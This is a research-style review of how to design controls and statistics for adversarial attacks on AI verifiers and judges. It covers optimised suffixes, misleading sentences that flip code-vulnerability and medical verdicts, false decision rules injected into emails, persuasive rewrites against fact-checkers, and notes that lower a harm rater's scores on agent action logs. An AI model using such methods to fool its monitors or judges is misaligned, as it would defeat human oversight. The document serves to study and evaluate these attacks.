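In the five sets, Jev gave the wrong yes/no answer for more than half of the documents and the right choice answer for all of them. General confusion would have caused errors in both formats. In the other four sets, the two formats failed at similar rates and the warning prevented most of the errors. Those suffixes may work more generally, perhaps because Jev treats them as evidence about the document. The overall 43% seems to combine at least two effects.

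The warning backfired in the five sets, and the team traced this to words the warning shares with the suffixes. Without the framing word, the suffixes for encyclopedia entries, patents and scientific abstracts flipped no answers to the plain yes/no question. With the warning added, the same shortened suffixes flipped 76 of 90 answers, apparently because the warning supplied the missing word. The low rates for altered suffixes in the earlier table therefore hold only for the plain question.

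The choice format can also be attacked. When the team searched for suffixes that change the choice answer on encyclopedia entries and patents, the new suffixes flipped that answer for 22 of 60 documents and the yes/no answer for only 2. The original suffixes showed the reverse pattern, as one would expect if each set exploits something specific to one format. On the short questions, however, a suffix the team found this way flipped about 80% of the answers in both formats.

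Like many attack studies, the test covers only one kind of document, in this case those for which "yes" is correct. The original suffixes raised the average probability of "no" to between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the set, but a model that couldn't tell which answer was correct would also give about 0.5. Adding the suffixes to documents for which "no" is correct, which the datasets already contain, would show whether they push Jev toward "no" or only make it less certain. With the warning, the average probability of "no" in the five sets rose to 0.64–0.79, which suggests a push toward "no", but a default to "no" could produce the same figures.

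### Transfer to other questions

Liu, Wang and Xiao also tried each suffix on the other eight sets, without further search. A suffix that exploited how Jev recognises sports should fail on a question about patents. Success there would suggest that the questions share a weakness.

The flip rate averaged 18% over the 72 combinations but varied widely. The suffix flipped fewer than a fifth of the documents in 51 combinations and at least half in 11. One suffix, found on full scientific papers, flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other sets and 45% in a sixth. Those six combinations account for roughly two fifths of all the transfer. The other eight suffixes averaged at most about 13%.

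The same suffix flipped only half of the unseen papers in its own set. Those papers are the longest documents in the study, so a suffix that works on them may have to be unusually strong, and a few words may have more effect in a short text. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because six suffixes found on long emails flipped about three quarters of other long emails but only 12% of the short, easy ones.

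Some questions were also easier to attack. On average, suffixes from other sets flipped 45% of the texts about space, about as many as that set's own suffix did. The neutral note and the shuffled suffix flipped none of these texts, so the texts were not simply unstable.

Transfer is good evidence that some of the suffixes exploit a weakness in how Jev handles yes/no questions, whatever the subject. It is weaker evidence that the nine searches found this weakness independently, because all nine began with the same text and drew on nearly the same list of words, and six of the suffixes still contain the framing word. Searches from unrelated starting texts would be a better test. Every question also asked whether a document belongs to a category, and every attack pushed the answer from "yes" to "no".

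The weakness is harder to identify because Jev's developer has not published its weights, architecture or training data. Tang and Zheng reviewed the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models in *Typed Decision Models* (2026). They noted that nearly all the work on Jev covered a single version, so nobody could tell whether its behavior would last. Birur and colleagues later compared seven decision models, including two versions of Jev, and found large differences in how easily an attacker could steer them. The researchers fitted each suffix to one document and one wrong answer, so their results don't show whether a universal suffix would work on other models.

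In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the newer Jev 1.14 gave the same decision both times for all 50 repeated requests, but by the rule of three, up to 6% of decisions could still change. That is no evidence of greater stability, because only 2% of 1,000 repeats gave a different choice in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares Jev with language models on political science tasks. Only a new search for suffixes could show whether the underlying weakness had gone from a new version, because the team sent the nine old suffixes to TypeSafe before publication, and the company could have trained Jev to resist those particular strings.

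## Misleading sentences and controls for meaning

Shuffling the suffixes that flipped Jev's answers removed their effect, so length and vocabulary alone could not explain it. The same control is much less informative when the attack is an ordinary sentence. If a misleading remark fools a verifier and random tokens of the same length don't, this shows only that the verifier responds to meaningful text, because any other sensible remark in the same place might have worked as well.

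Random tokens differ from a misleading sentence in at least three ways. They aren't fluent, they are unrelated to the topic, and they make no point that could affect the verdict. A better set of controls changes these properties one at a time.

| Added text | Fluent | On the topic | Bears on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant paragraph | Yes | No | No |
| Restatement of something already there | Yes | Yes | Adds nothing new |
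| Doubt about a minor point | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Doubt about the main point | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests LLM judges with two edits. One appends a fluent paragraph about food to the losing answer. The other lengthens an answer with on-topic sentences that repeat what it already says. A judge that favours answers with the food paragraph is sensitive to extra prose of any sort, whereas one that favours only the repetitive answers may be scoring repetition as thoroughness.

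*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and compares persuasive paragraphs with neutral ones of matching length and fluency. Two models stayed close to 100% accurate when every round of conversation included a neutral paragraph, but a single persuasive paragraph lowered accuracy much more. The neutral paragraphs contained generic comments that favoured no answer, so they may still have been less relevant to the question than the persuasive ones.

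### Distractor sentences in reading tests

Researchers faced this problem before LLM judges existed. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added misleading text to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked models questions that the original paragraphs answered. For their main attack, they changed names, numbers or adjectives in the question and turned the result into a statement with a false answer. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer. Jia and Liang then tried up to five approved versions on the model and kept the most damaging one.

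The team also tried a randomly chosen approved sentence and two kinds of ten-word gibberish. The table gives the average F1 score of four models. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Added text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7 |
| Related sentence, worst of up to five | 31.3 |
| Related sentence, chosen at random | 43.4 |
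| Gibberish found by search, with words from the question allowed | 6.7 |
| Gibberish found by search, common words only | 46.1 |

A random related sentence caused nearly three quarters of the damage that the worst one did, so most of the damage didn't depend on the search. The common-word gibberish isn't a random control, because the attack chose its words using up to thousands of queries per question. Jia and Liang reported no result for common words chosen without a search.

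The transfer tests are a rough substitute. The four models came from two architectures, and gibberish optimised against one architecture lowered the other's F1 only to about 55 on average. Most of the damage from gibberish therefore depended on fitting it to the model.

The models' mistakes are also evidence that the related sentences worked as intended. In 96.6% of failures, the model took its answer from the added sentence. If the extra text had only confused the model, more of its wrong answers should have come from elsewhere in the paragraph.

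Human results on the same test show how a search can create an apparent effect. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with the worst of up to five added sentences, but only to 89.2 with a random one. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups read the same unedited paragraph, at least one is likely to make a mistake. When people made new mistakes, they took the answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

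A result can also mislead when an added sentence does no harm. After training on adversarial sentences, one model's F1 under the main attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it reached only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varied both the position and the false answers during training. Controls need similar variety, since a model may ignore a neutral sentence only because it has learned to skip that position.

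### One true sentence and two matched controls

The distractor sentences were false or irrelevant. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead tried to mislead models with a sentence that the source supports. Its one-relation attack targets a single link between the evidence and the conclusion. An attacking model lists the links in an argument and scores each on whether the verdict depends on it and how open it is to doubt. The model then writes sentences that cast doubt on the top-scoring link without stating the wrong answer.

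The team tested the attack on two tasks. In one, a model reads a medical abstract and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. In the other, it acts as a code verifier and decides whether a function is vulnerable. The attack adds a misleading sentence, either as an extra line in the abstract or as an analyst's note beside the unchanged function.

One function had a flaw that could let the contents of a log inject a script into a web page. The attack added an accurate but unrelated note that a write to memory stayed within its limits. The model changed its correct verdict to "safe", with a confidence of 0.98.

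With up to ten sentences per case, the attack overturned an average of 54.9% of initially correct answers from eight proprietary models and 80.0% from ten open-weight ones. These figures have no control. Hu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on 100 cases from each task, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both attacker and target. Each condition had three sentences per case, so the attack had no more tries than its controls.

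One control casts doubt on a link that the verdict doesn't depend on. For this control, the attacking model gets the same instructions and targets the same wrong answer as in the real attack. The other control restates a detail from the evidence behind the important link, and its instructions forbid any caveat. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three sentences flipped the verdict, with the average for a single sentence in brackets.

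| Added sentence | Medicine | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the important link | 55% (35.7%) | 37% (20.0%) | 46.0% (27.8%) |
| Doubt about an unimportant link | 27% (15.3%) | 21% (11.0%) | 24.0% (13.2%) |
| Neutral restatement | 11% (4.7%) | 28% (17.0%) | 19.5% (10.8%) |

Overall, the attack beat the two controls, casting doubt on an unimportant link and neutral restatement, by 22.0 and 26.5 percentage points respectively. For a single sentence, the margins were 14.6 and 17.0 points. The comparison is fair because the search budgets were equal, but the size of the advantage still depends on the budget.

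Because all three conditions used the same cases, Hu and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two conditions gave different results. In 54 cases only the attack succeeded, and in 10 only the doubt about an unimportant link did. If the two were equally effective, each of these 64 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 2 in 100 million. Against the restatement, the split was 65 to 12. The 95% intervals for the difference in success rate are about 15 to 29 percentage points for the first comparison and 19 to 34 for the second.

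The combined result hides a large difference between the tasks. In medicine, only the attack flipped the verdict in 46 cases, and only the restatement did in 2. In code, the counts were 19 and 10 (p = 0.136). The attack's flip rate in code was 9 points higher, with an interval from about −1 to 19, and the restatement flipped three quarters as many verdicts as the attack did.

Hu and colleagues suggest that drawing attention to the important evidence is enough to change many verdicts on code. But the changes may have simpler explanations. The model's answers may vary between runs, and three tries give the verdict three chances to change. The original code also came with no analyst's note, so adding any note may affect the verdict. Three repeats without a note would measure the first effect, and three notes about the function's layout would help measure the second.

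The study varies whether the sentence addresses an important link or an unimportant detail, and whether it raises a doubt about it or restates it neutrally. It tested three of the four combinations, leaving out a neutral restatement of an unimportant detail. Without that condition, the results cannot show whether doubt has the same effect wherever it is aimed or works mainly when aimed at an important link.

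The unimportant-link control also differs from the attack in more than the importance of the link. The attack's scoring favours links that are open to doubt, whereas the control picks an eligible unimportant link at random. Some unimportant links may be so well supported that no true sentence could cast much doubt on them. The control would match the attack more closely if it used unimportant links that scored the same for openness to doubt as the links attacked.

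### When a true sentence changes the right answer

All of this counts every changed verdict as an error, which assumes that the added sentence is label-preserving. Hu and colleagues support the assumption with a logical argument. If the source already implies the sentence, adding the sentence creates no new logical consequences:

consequences(source + sentence) = consequences(source)

An answer that depends only on what the source implies must therefore stay the same.

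The argument is valid for sentences that the source strictly implies, but the study used a looser test. It asked GPT-5.6 Luna, which had written the sentences, whether the source supported each one, allowing reasonable interpretations. Even by this test, Luna judged 52 of its 438 successful medical sentences (11.9%) and 17 of its 407 successful code sentences (4.2%) unsupported. These sentences came from the main ten-try attack on Luna, not from the comparison with controls.

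A supported sentence can also affect how a reasonable person weighs evidence. A medical abstract may imply a limitation without discussing it, and spelling it out could make "maybe" a more defensible answer than "yes". That change would count as a successful attack in the study, whose prompt calls for this kind of remark, such as that the sample is small or that a correlation may not be causal.

The unimportant-link control can't separate a weakness in the model from a sensible response to a caveat, because a careful doctor would also react more strongly to doubt about the main finding than to doubt about a side issue. The 28-point gap in medicine could reflect either or both.

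Human experts could help separate these. One group would answer from the original abstracts and another from the edited ones, and neither would know about the attack. If the edit changed the experts' answers nearly as often as the model's, the error would not be specific to the model. Jia and Liang ran a similar check with crowdworkers, but Hu and colleagues relied on the original benchmark labels.

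The assumption that the right answer stays the same is safer for code, because an analyst's remark about memory can't remove a flaw that allows script injection. But for code, the neutral restatement did almost as well as the attack, so the evidence that the sentence's meaning matters is strongest in medicine, where the assumption is less certain.

### Placeholder text that flips three verdicts in ten

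A much less subtle attack leaves the task unchanged but gives the model a false rule for deciding. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) add text to an email. The text defines spam, or legitimate mail, too narrowly and then points out that the email doesn't fit the definition. On a spam test, the attack flipped 96.1% of the verdicts that Gemma-3-27B had originally got right.

The added text averaged about 200 tokens. To check whether length alone could explain the result, the team replaced that text with the kind of placeholder text designers use to fill a page.

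| Added text | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.1% |
| Attack without its stated conclusion | 92.3% |
| The same, padded to 201 tokens | 93.2% |
| Placeholder text, 201 tokens | 30.7% |
| Placeholder text, 402 tokens | 30.1% |

Three prompts designed to resist such attacks made little difference to the placeholder results, which ranged from 24% to 31%. Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that irrelevant text doesn't meaningfully increase the success rate. But the rate counts only emails that the model had classified correctly, so with no added text it should be close to zero apart from noise, and 30% is a large effect by comparison.

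Subtracting the control's effect leaves 65.4 percentage points for the attack, which is still very large. But the placeholder text may not be a good control. Doubling it from 201 to 402 tokens made no difference, so the model was probably reacting to the kind of text rather than the amount. If so, the experiment hasn't measured the effect of 200 tokens of ordinary prose.

The same study points to a likely cause. Before building the attack, the team had another model list common signs of spam, and several of those signs describe random or nonsensical text. Gemma may also associate such text with spam. If so, the filler is far from neutral for this task, like the blank answers that some judges accept.

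If so, the flips should go mainly one way, from legitimate to spam. The test set had 500 emails of each kind, but the study doesn't report success rates by class. Suppose Gemma originally got equal numbers of each right. If the placeholder text flipped only legitimate emails, it flipped about 61% of them. The full attack, with an overall success rate of 96.1%, must have flipped at least 92% of each class.

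The attack's effect would therefore be at least 92 points on spam but only 31 to 39 points on legitimate emails. Subtracting 30.7 from both would greatly understate the danger of spam getting through, and would also overstate how much the attack adds when the attacker wants legitimate mail blocked. A legitimate email that ends with 200 tokens of nonsense may reasonably look suspicious, so some of the control's flips may not be mistakes.

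The study also uses a closer control, which keeps the attack's template and length but picks the false rules at random, without checking that the email breaks them.

| Task, with Gemma-3-27B | Rules the text breaks | Random rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 96.1% | 89.9% | 6.2 points |
| Toxic comments | 93.7% | 70.7% | 23.0 points |
| Film reviews | 93.9% | 75.5% | 18.4 points |

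On spam, the random rules worked almost as well as the chosen ones. Of the chosen rules' 65.4-point advantage over placeholder text, 59.2 points came from presenting false rules in this form and 6.2 from choosing rules that the email breaks. Most of the effect seems to come from the model accepting a stated standard and from the claim that the email fails it, whether or not that claim is true. The 6.2 points understate the value of choosing well, because an email will break some random rules by chance.

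### Persuasion compared with paraphrase

Attacks that rewrite a text need a different control, because they add no passage that could be replaced with filler. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite factual claims with 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. The same model also wrote a neutral paraphrase of each claim, to control for the effects of rewriting and of the model's style.

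The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa-based fact-checking model, which also received the evidence needed to check each claim. FEVER and FEVEROUS are sets of claims about facts in Wikipedia.

| Version of the claim | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Persuasive, average over techniques | 76.4% | 72.6% |
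| Persuasive, worst of 15 versions | 16.4% | 25.0% |

Persuasive rewriting lowered accuracy by about 15 points more than paraphrasing did on both datasets. This comparison is fair because it sets one rewrite against another. The worst-case figures are not comparable, because the attacker chose among 15 persuasive versions and the control had only one paraphrase. If each paraphrase had an independent 3% chance of causing an error, at least one of 15 would cause an error 37% of the time. Paraphrases of the same claim would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the study doesn't measure it.

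Choosing the worst version also increases the effect of rewriting errors. An annotator checked 690 persuasive claims against the evidence without seeing the originals, and the team dropped eight techniques that too often changed the correct verdict. Among the 15 that remained, 90.2% of the sampled claims kept their label, 8.2% became impossible to verify and 1.6% changed from true to false or the reverse. If these errors occurred independently in each version, 79% of claims would have at least one faulty version among the 15, and an attacker looking for the most damaging version would often find a faulty one.

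Even the average result may partly reflect faulty rewrites. Roughly 10% of claims lost their label, and if the model erred on all of them, they could account for about half of the 17.9-point fall on FEVER. A system that must answer "true" or "false" has no correct option when the evidence can't settle a claim.

The direction of the errors fits this concern. Someone spreading disinformation wants false claims to pass as true. With evidence available, an average persuasive rewrite achieved this for only 7.0% of the false claims the model had originally caught on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS, but it made the model reject 39.2% and 44.9% of the true claims it had originally accepted. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the model failing to match reworded claims to their evidence and defaulting to "false". Leite and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for paraphrases, so it is unclear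 whether paraphrases cause a milder form of the same problem.

Vague wording is the main exception. It got 38% of false claims accepted on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. For example, replacing an exact number of days with an approximate period makes a claim harder to contradict.

The team also checked length. The original claims averaged 17.5 tokens, and persuasion added an average of 1.4 while paraphrasing removed 2.0. Individual persuasion techniques varied much more, since changing the subject added 10.4 tokens and turning a claim into a slogan removed 9.0. Vague wording changed the length by only 0.4 tokens, and four of the techniques that added the most text rarely got false claims accepted when the model had evidence. Length therefore doesn't explain why some techniques got false claims accepted in that setting. The study doesn't report how often each technique made the model reject true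 claims, which was by far the more common error, so extra or missing words could still have contributed to it.

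## What the cases share, and what a convincing design needs

Every study in this table compared an attack with something milder, but every control differed from its attack in something other than the feature being tested. "By construction" means the added text can't plausibly turn a bad answer into a good one.

| Study and control | Matched | Not matched | Right verdict checked | Unseen inputs | Main doubt left |
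|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong: random suffixes | Length, place | Vocabulary, search | By construction | No | Prompts chosen because the attack worked |
| Shihab and colleagues: neutral filler | Not specified | Amount and place unknown | By people, for a sample of attacked chains | Not needed, no search | Amount of added text |
| Maloyan and colleagues: random text | Length, place | Vocabulary, search | By construction | No | Number of tries |
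| Maloyan and colleagues: shuffled suffixes | Length, place, vocabulary | Order, whole words, search | By construction | No | Word order or broken words |
| *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*: random tokens | Length | Vocabulary, repetition, search | By construction | Yes | Which property raises the score |
| Tiwari and colleagues: random tokens | Length, place | Vocabulary, search | By construction | Yes, eight solutions | Reward with random tokens in place |
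| Zhao and colleagues: several answers without content | Lack of content | Length | By construction | Not needed, no search | Default to "yes" |
| Liu, Wang and Xiao: shuffled suffixes | Length, place, vocabulary | Order, search | By word lists only | Yes | Only documents with the answer "yes" |
| Liu, Tang and Tung: placeholder text | Length, place | Fluency, relevance | Assumed | No | Placeholder text may look like spam |
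| Hu and colleagues: doubt about an unimportant link | Fluency, instructions, search | Place, openness to doubt | By a model, for the main attack | No | Weakness or sensible caution |
| Leite and colleagues: paraphrase | Rewriting model, meaning | Number of versions | By people, for a sample | Not needed for averages | Default to "false" |

The most common gap between the attacks and their controls is in search, since most of the attacks could try many texts and keep the best, while most of the controls had only one try.

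Position is easier to match, but a difference can go unnoticed. In the medical half of their study, Hu and colleagues inserted each misleading sentence after the evidence it comments on, so sentences questioning an unimportant link also appeared in a different part of the abstract from those questioning an important one. Putting both kinds of sentence in the same place would separate the effect of the target from the effect of position.

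Liu, Wang and Xiao matched length and position more closely in tests on records of an AI agent's actions. The decision model Jev rated each record for harm from 0 to 4, and a score of 2 or more meant "unsafe". The attack added a note to text the agent had received from outside, such as an email. On one benchmark, a note optimised on ten records made Jev rate 9 of 30 unseen unsafe records as safe, compared with one for the hand-written note that the search started from. The optimised note lowered the harm score of all 30 records by more than 0.05, while filler of the same length in the same position did so for at most two.

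On a second benchmark, the optimised note flipped only one of 30 verdicts, but it again lowered every score by more than 0.05. Counting flips alone would not have revealed this drop, so a study should report the verifier's scores, when available, as well as its verdicts.

Attacks with several parts need a control for each part. Li and colleagues found that conventional attacks failed against Alibaba's commercial judging platform, but a combination of optimised text and a long suffix worked. To show what the suffix contributed, an experimenter would keep the optimised text and replace the suffix with neutral text of equal length. In another run, they would keep the suffix and leave the answer unoptimised.

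### An equal search for the control

If one random text succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the experiment by Maloyan and colleagues, random suffixes flipped 1.2% of one judge's verdicts and the optimised suffixes flipped 31.2%. With p = 0.012 and N = 30, the formula gives 30.4%. By that estimate, trying 30 random suffixes on each pair of answers would flip about as many verdicts as the attack, whose optimiser tests a batch of candidates at every step.

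This calculation overestimates how many pairs the control would flip, because it assumes that every pair is equally easy to flip. A judge that gives one answer a probability of 0.51 may change its verdict after almost any edit, but a judge that gives it 0.95 rarely will. Extra tries therefore mostly flip the same close cases again. The table shows four ways an average rate of 1.2% could arise.

| Which pairs a random suffix can flip | After one try | After 30 tries |
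|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 1.2% of the time | 1.2% | 30.4% |
| A tenth of the pairs, 12% of the time | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 2.4% of the pairs, half of the time | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.2% of the pairs, every time | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Flips do cluster in real results, so repeated tries flip fewer verdicts than they would if each try were independent. When Hu and colleagues cast doubt on an unimportant link in a medical abstract, a single sentence flipped 15.3% of verdicts on average. Three independent tries at that rate would flip the verdict at least once in 39% of cases, but the observed figure was 27%. The observed rate was below the rate expected under independence for all three kinds of sentence in both tasks. In the main medical experiment on eight proprietary models, the first sentence flipped about 19% of verdicts and the best of ten flipped 58%, compared with about 87% expected under independence.

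Nobody knows in advance how strongly successes will cluster, so the formula can't replace an experiment. The control needs N random candidates, and the experimenter has to choose among them by the same rule as in the attack. If the attack counts as successful when any of its 30 suffixes flips a verdict, so should the control. If the attack keeps the suffix with the highest score and tests it again, the control should do the same with its highest-scoring random suffix.

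A universal attack needs a slightly different version of the control, because the experimenter searches for the attack on one set of documents and reports results on another. Suppose an experimenter tries 5,000 random suffixes on ten documents, and each suffix has an independent 1.2% chance of flipping each document. About 29 suffixes will flip exactly two of the ten, and probably one will flip three. The best random suffix will then appear to have a 30% success rate, but on new documents its rate will fall back to 1.2%. Testing on unseen documents removes this luck from the results of both the attack and the control, while a random suffix that really works will keep its advantage.

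The budget should include every candidate the attack scored, including those scored during training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the attack scored 768,000 responses in training (1,500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt), while the control had 800. For the Llama reward model, extending the earlier estimate to the best of 768,000 random strings gives a score of about +0.3, far below the attack's average of +33.64. If random scores are roughly normal, the unequal budget can't explain that gap. An unequal budget matters much more when the gap is small, as in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, where the attack tried 50 tokens at each position and the control tried one.

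The source of the random candidates also matters, even when budgets are equal. If the attack builds its suffixes from a list of 110 words, comparing it with random suffixes from the same list tests what the search contributes. Comparing it with random tokens from the verifier's whole vocabulary tests the word list and the search together. Reporting both comparisons can show how much of the success comes from a well-chosen list.

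When the verifier's answers vary between runs, unedited inputs need as many tries as edited ones. Hu and colleagues ran two of their models, each with 32 billion parameters, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes the output partly random. If an unedited input had a 10% chance of a different verdict on each run, ten runs would produce at least one up to 65% of the time.

One of the two, DeepSeek-R1-32B, was right about only 55.3% of code functions, where guessing would give 50%. The best of ten sentences flipped 99.3% of its initially correct verdicts, but a model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one wrong answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time. A single sentence, chosen without testing any on the model, provides better evidence. It flipped 73.1% of the correct verdicts, well above the 50% that guessing would produce.

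### The same items in both conditions

The attack and the control should use the same items because some items are much easier to flip than others. For example, if a verifier has rejected 200 wrong answers, an experimenter can give the attack and a random control 30 tries each on every answer, then count how many answers the verifier accepts under each method.

| | Control succeeds | Control fails | Total |
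|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Attack fails | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The attack succeeds on 25% of the answers and the control on 18%, so the difference is 7 percentage points. The 30 answers that both flip and the 144 that neither flips contribute nothing to this difference. It comes entirely from the 20 answers that only the attack flips and the 6 that only the control flips:

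(20 − 6)/200 = 7%

By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as this would have a probability of about 0.9% if the two were equally effective. For the interval, let b be the number of answers that only the attack flips, c the number that only the control flips, and n the total:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 2.5 points, and a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. If the experimenter had ignored the pairing and treated the two rates as independent samples, the interval would have run from about −1 to 15 points, and the data would have seemed compatible with no effect.

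The items also have to be independent. Shihab and colleagues generated five chains of reasoning for each problem, and chains for the same problem probably tend to respond alike. A confidence interval should reflect the number of problems, for instance by resampling problems with all their chains. Otherwise five similar results count as five separate pieces of evidence.

### When one result is significant and the other isn't

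Many studies compare an attack and its control only indirectly, concluding that the two differ because the attack has a statistically significant effect and the control does not. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in 2006 that this doesn't follow, because two effects of almost the same size may fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues call the effect of neutral filler on Math-Shepherd insignificant, but filler lowered the correlation by 0.012 ± 0.005, slightly more than confidence phrases did (0.011 ± 0.004). If both are 95% intervals from independent samples, filler's effect is larger by 0.001, with an interval from about −0.005 to 0.007. The same calculation for restated steps gives a difference from filler of 0.116, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.14, so those two effects do differ, although the two edits may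 have added different amounts of text.

Comparing an attack with two controls can mislead in the same way. In the code experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack did significantly better than doubt about an unimportant link (p = 0.005) but not significantly better than a neutral restatement (p = 0.136). These results don't show that restatements are more harmful than doubts about unimportant links. Their success rates were 28% and 21%, and with 100 cases each, an unpaired interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 19 points, which includes zero.

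A direct comparison can also confirm a difference. The attack beat the restatement by 44 points in medicine and by 9 points in code. These are separate cases, so the uncertainties add, and the interval for the 35-point gap is about 20 to 50 points. Because that interval excludes zero, it shows that the restatement control behaved differently in the two tasks. A tiny p-value in one task and a p-value of 0.136 in the other would not be enough to show this.

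### Evidence that a control has no effect

A control may show no significant effect because it was tested on too few items. To claim that filler does nothing, an experimenter has to decide beforehand the largest effect that would still be negligible, called the equivalence margin. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies within this margin in both directions. Experimenters usually use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to testing each side at the 5% level.

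Suppose the same 200 answers go to the verifier once with filler and once unchanged. Four verdicts flip only with filler and two flip only in the unchanged repeat. The estimated effect of filler is 1 point, with a 90% interval from about −1 to 3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the filler counts as neutral. With a margin of 2, the result is undecided and the experimenter needs more answers.

The right margin depends on the size of the attack's effect. If an attack flips 60% of verdicts, filler that accounts for up to 5 points makes little difference. If the attack's flip rate is only 7 points above the rate with no change, filler could account for most of the effect and still fall within the same margin. Choosing the margin before seeing the results prevents the experimenter from adjusting it to fit the control's result.

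The same margin should apply to the attack. In *EST-PRM*, any margin wide enough to make the filler's effect negligible would do the same for the confidence phrases, because their interval ends lower. Shihab and colleagues could treat both edits as harmless or both as slightly harmful, but their figures don't support treating only the phrases as a weakness.

### Negative controls

In epidemiology, a negative control is a comparison in which the supposed cause can't be at work. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out the method in 2010. Suppose people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than people who don't. The vaccine may protect them, or people who were already healthier may be more likely to get vaccinated. Deaths in summer can help separate these explanations, since a flu vaccine can hardly prevent them but good health can. If vaccinated people also die less often in summer,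 health probably explains part of the winter difference.

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) covers ways to use such controls to detect, reduce or correct bias. For any of these uses, a control must share every source of bias with the main comparison and lack only the supposed cause. Summer deaths would be a poor control if healthier people were as likely as others to die in summer.

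Sources of bias in testing an attack on a verifier include the length, strangeness and position of the text, the number of tries, and how the experimenter chose the items. Leong's random suffixes matched the optimised ones in length and position, but the choice of prompts favoured the attack. Choosing the prompts before running either condition would have removed that bias.

Random suffixes are a second treatment, but a test of a verifier can also use a second outcome, like summer deaths. The experimenter would attach the optimised suffix and ask the verifier something the attack didn't target, such as whether the answer uses a particular method. If the suffix disrupts this judgment as much as the main one, the verifier is probably confused in general. If the suffix leaves it unchanged, the attack is more specific. Across five of the nine document sets in the Jev study, the suffixes flipped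 80 of 150 yes/no answers but none of the answers to the same question in multiple-choice form.

An easy second question would prove little, since even a confused verifier might get it right. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) discusses this problem for experiments on simulated people. Telling a language model to play a person who has received some treatment may also change what sort of person it plays. The paper's remedy is to ask about something that the treatment can't affect but that depends on the same hidden traits. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated people probably differ too. But if the question is only weakly related to those traits, the experiment will look less biased than it is. A verifier's second question should therefore be about as difficult as the first, and the verifier should be about equally confident on both before the attack.

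Another kind of negative control removes the information needed for a correct verdict. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests training a cancer-detection model only on the parts of an image that contain no tissue. The model should do badly, and if it does well, something else must be revealing the diagnosis, such as differences between the hospitals' scanners. Zhao and colleagues' blank answers work the same way. A judge that accepts them can't be basing its verdict on the answer's content, so if it also accepts an attacked answer, that isn't good evidence that the attack text was the cause.

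### When the measure of success fails

All these comparisons assume that the experimenter can recognise a success. In attacks on a verifier, the experimenter must know the right verdict for every edited answer. Other attacks try to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, and a judge model decides whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. If the judge makes more mistakes on replies produced under attack, those mistakes will be counted as successful attacks.

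*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with human ratings. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages for harmful and harmless replies to the wrong counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

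Changing a judge's threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an area under the curve between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Such errors matter much more when an attack searches through many replies. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 replies, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless replies will produce at least one false success more than 99.99% of the time. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the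 share of flagged replies that people also found harmful. In the comparison they highlight, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

This correction can only lower the count of successful attacks, because people rated only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The study therefore can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The other judges' near-chance accuracy also applies only to these replies, which are probably harder to judge than a random sample. The results are strong evidence that flagged replies need human checks, but they don't measure the judges' accuracy on all attacked text.

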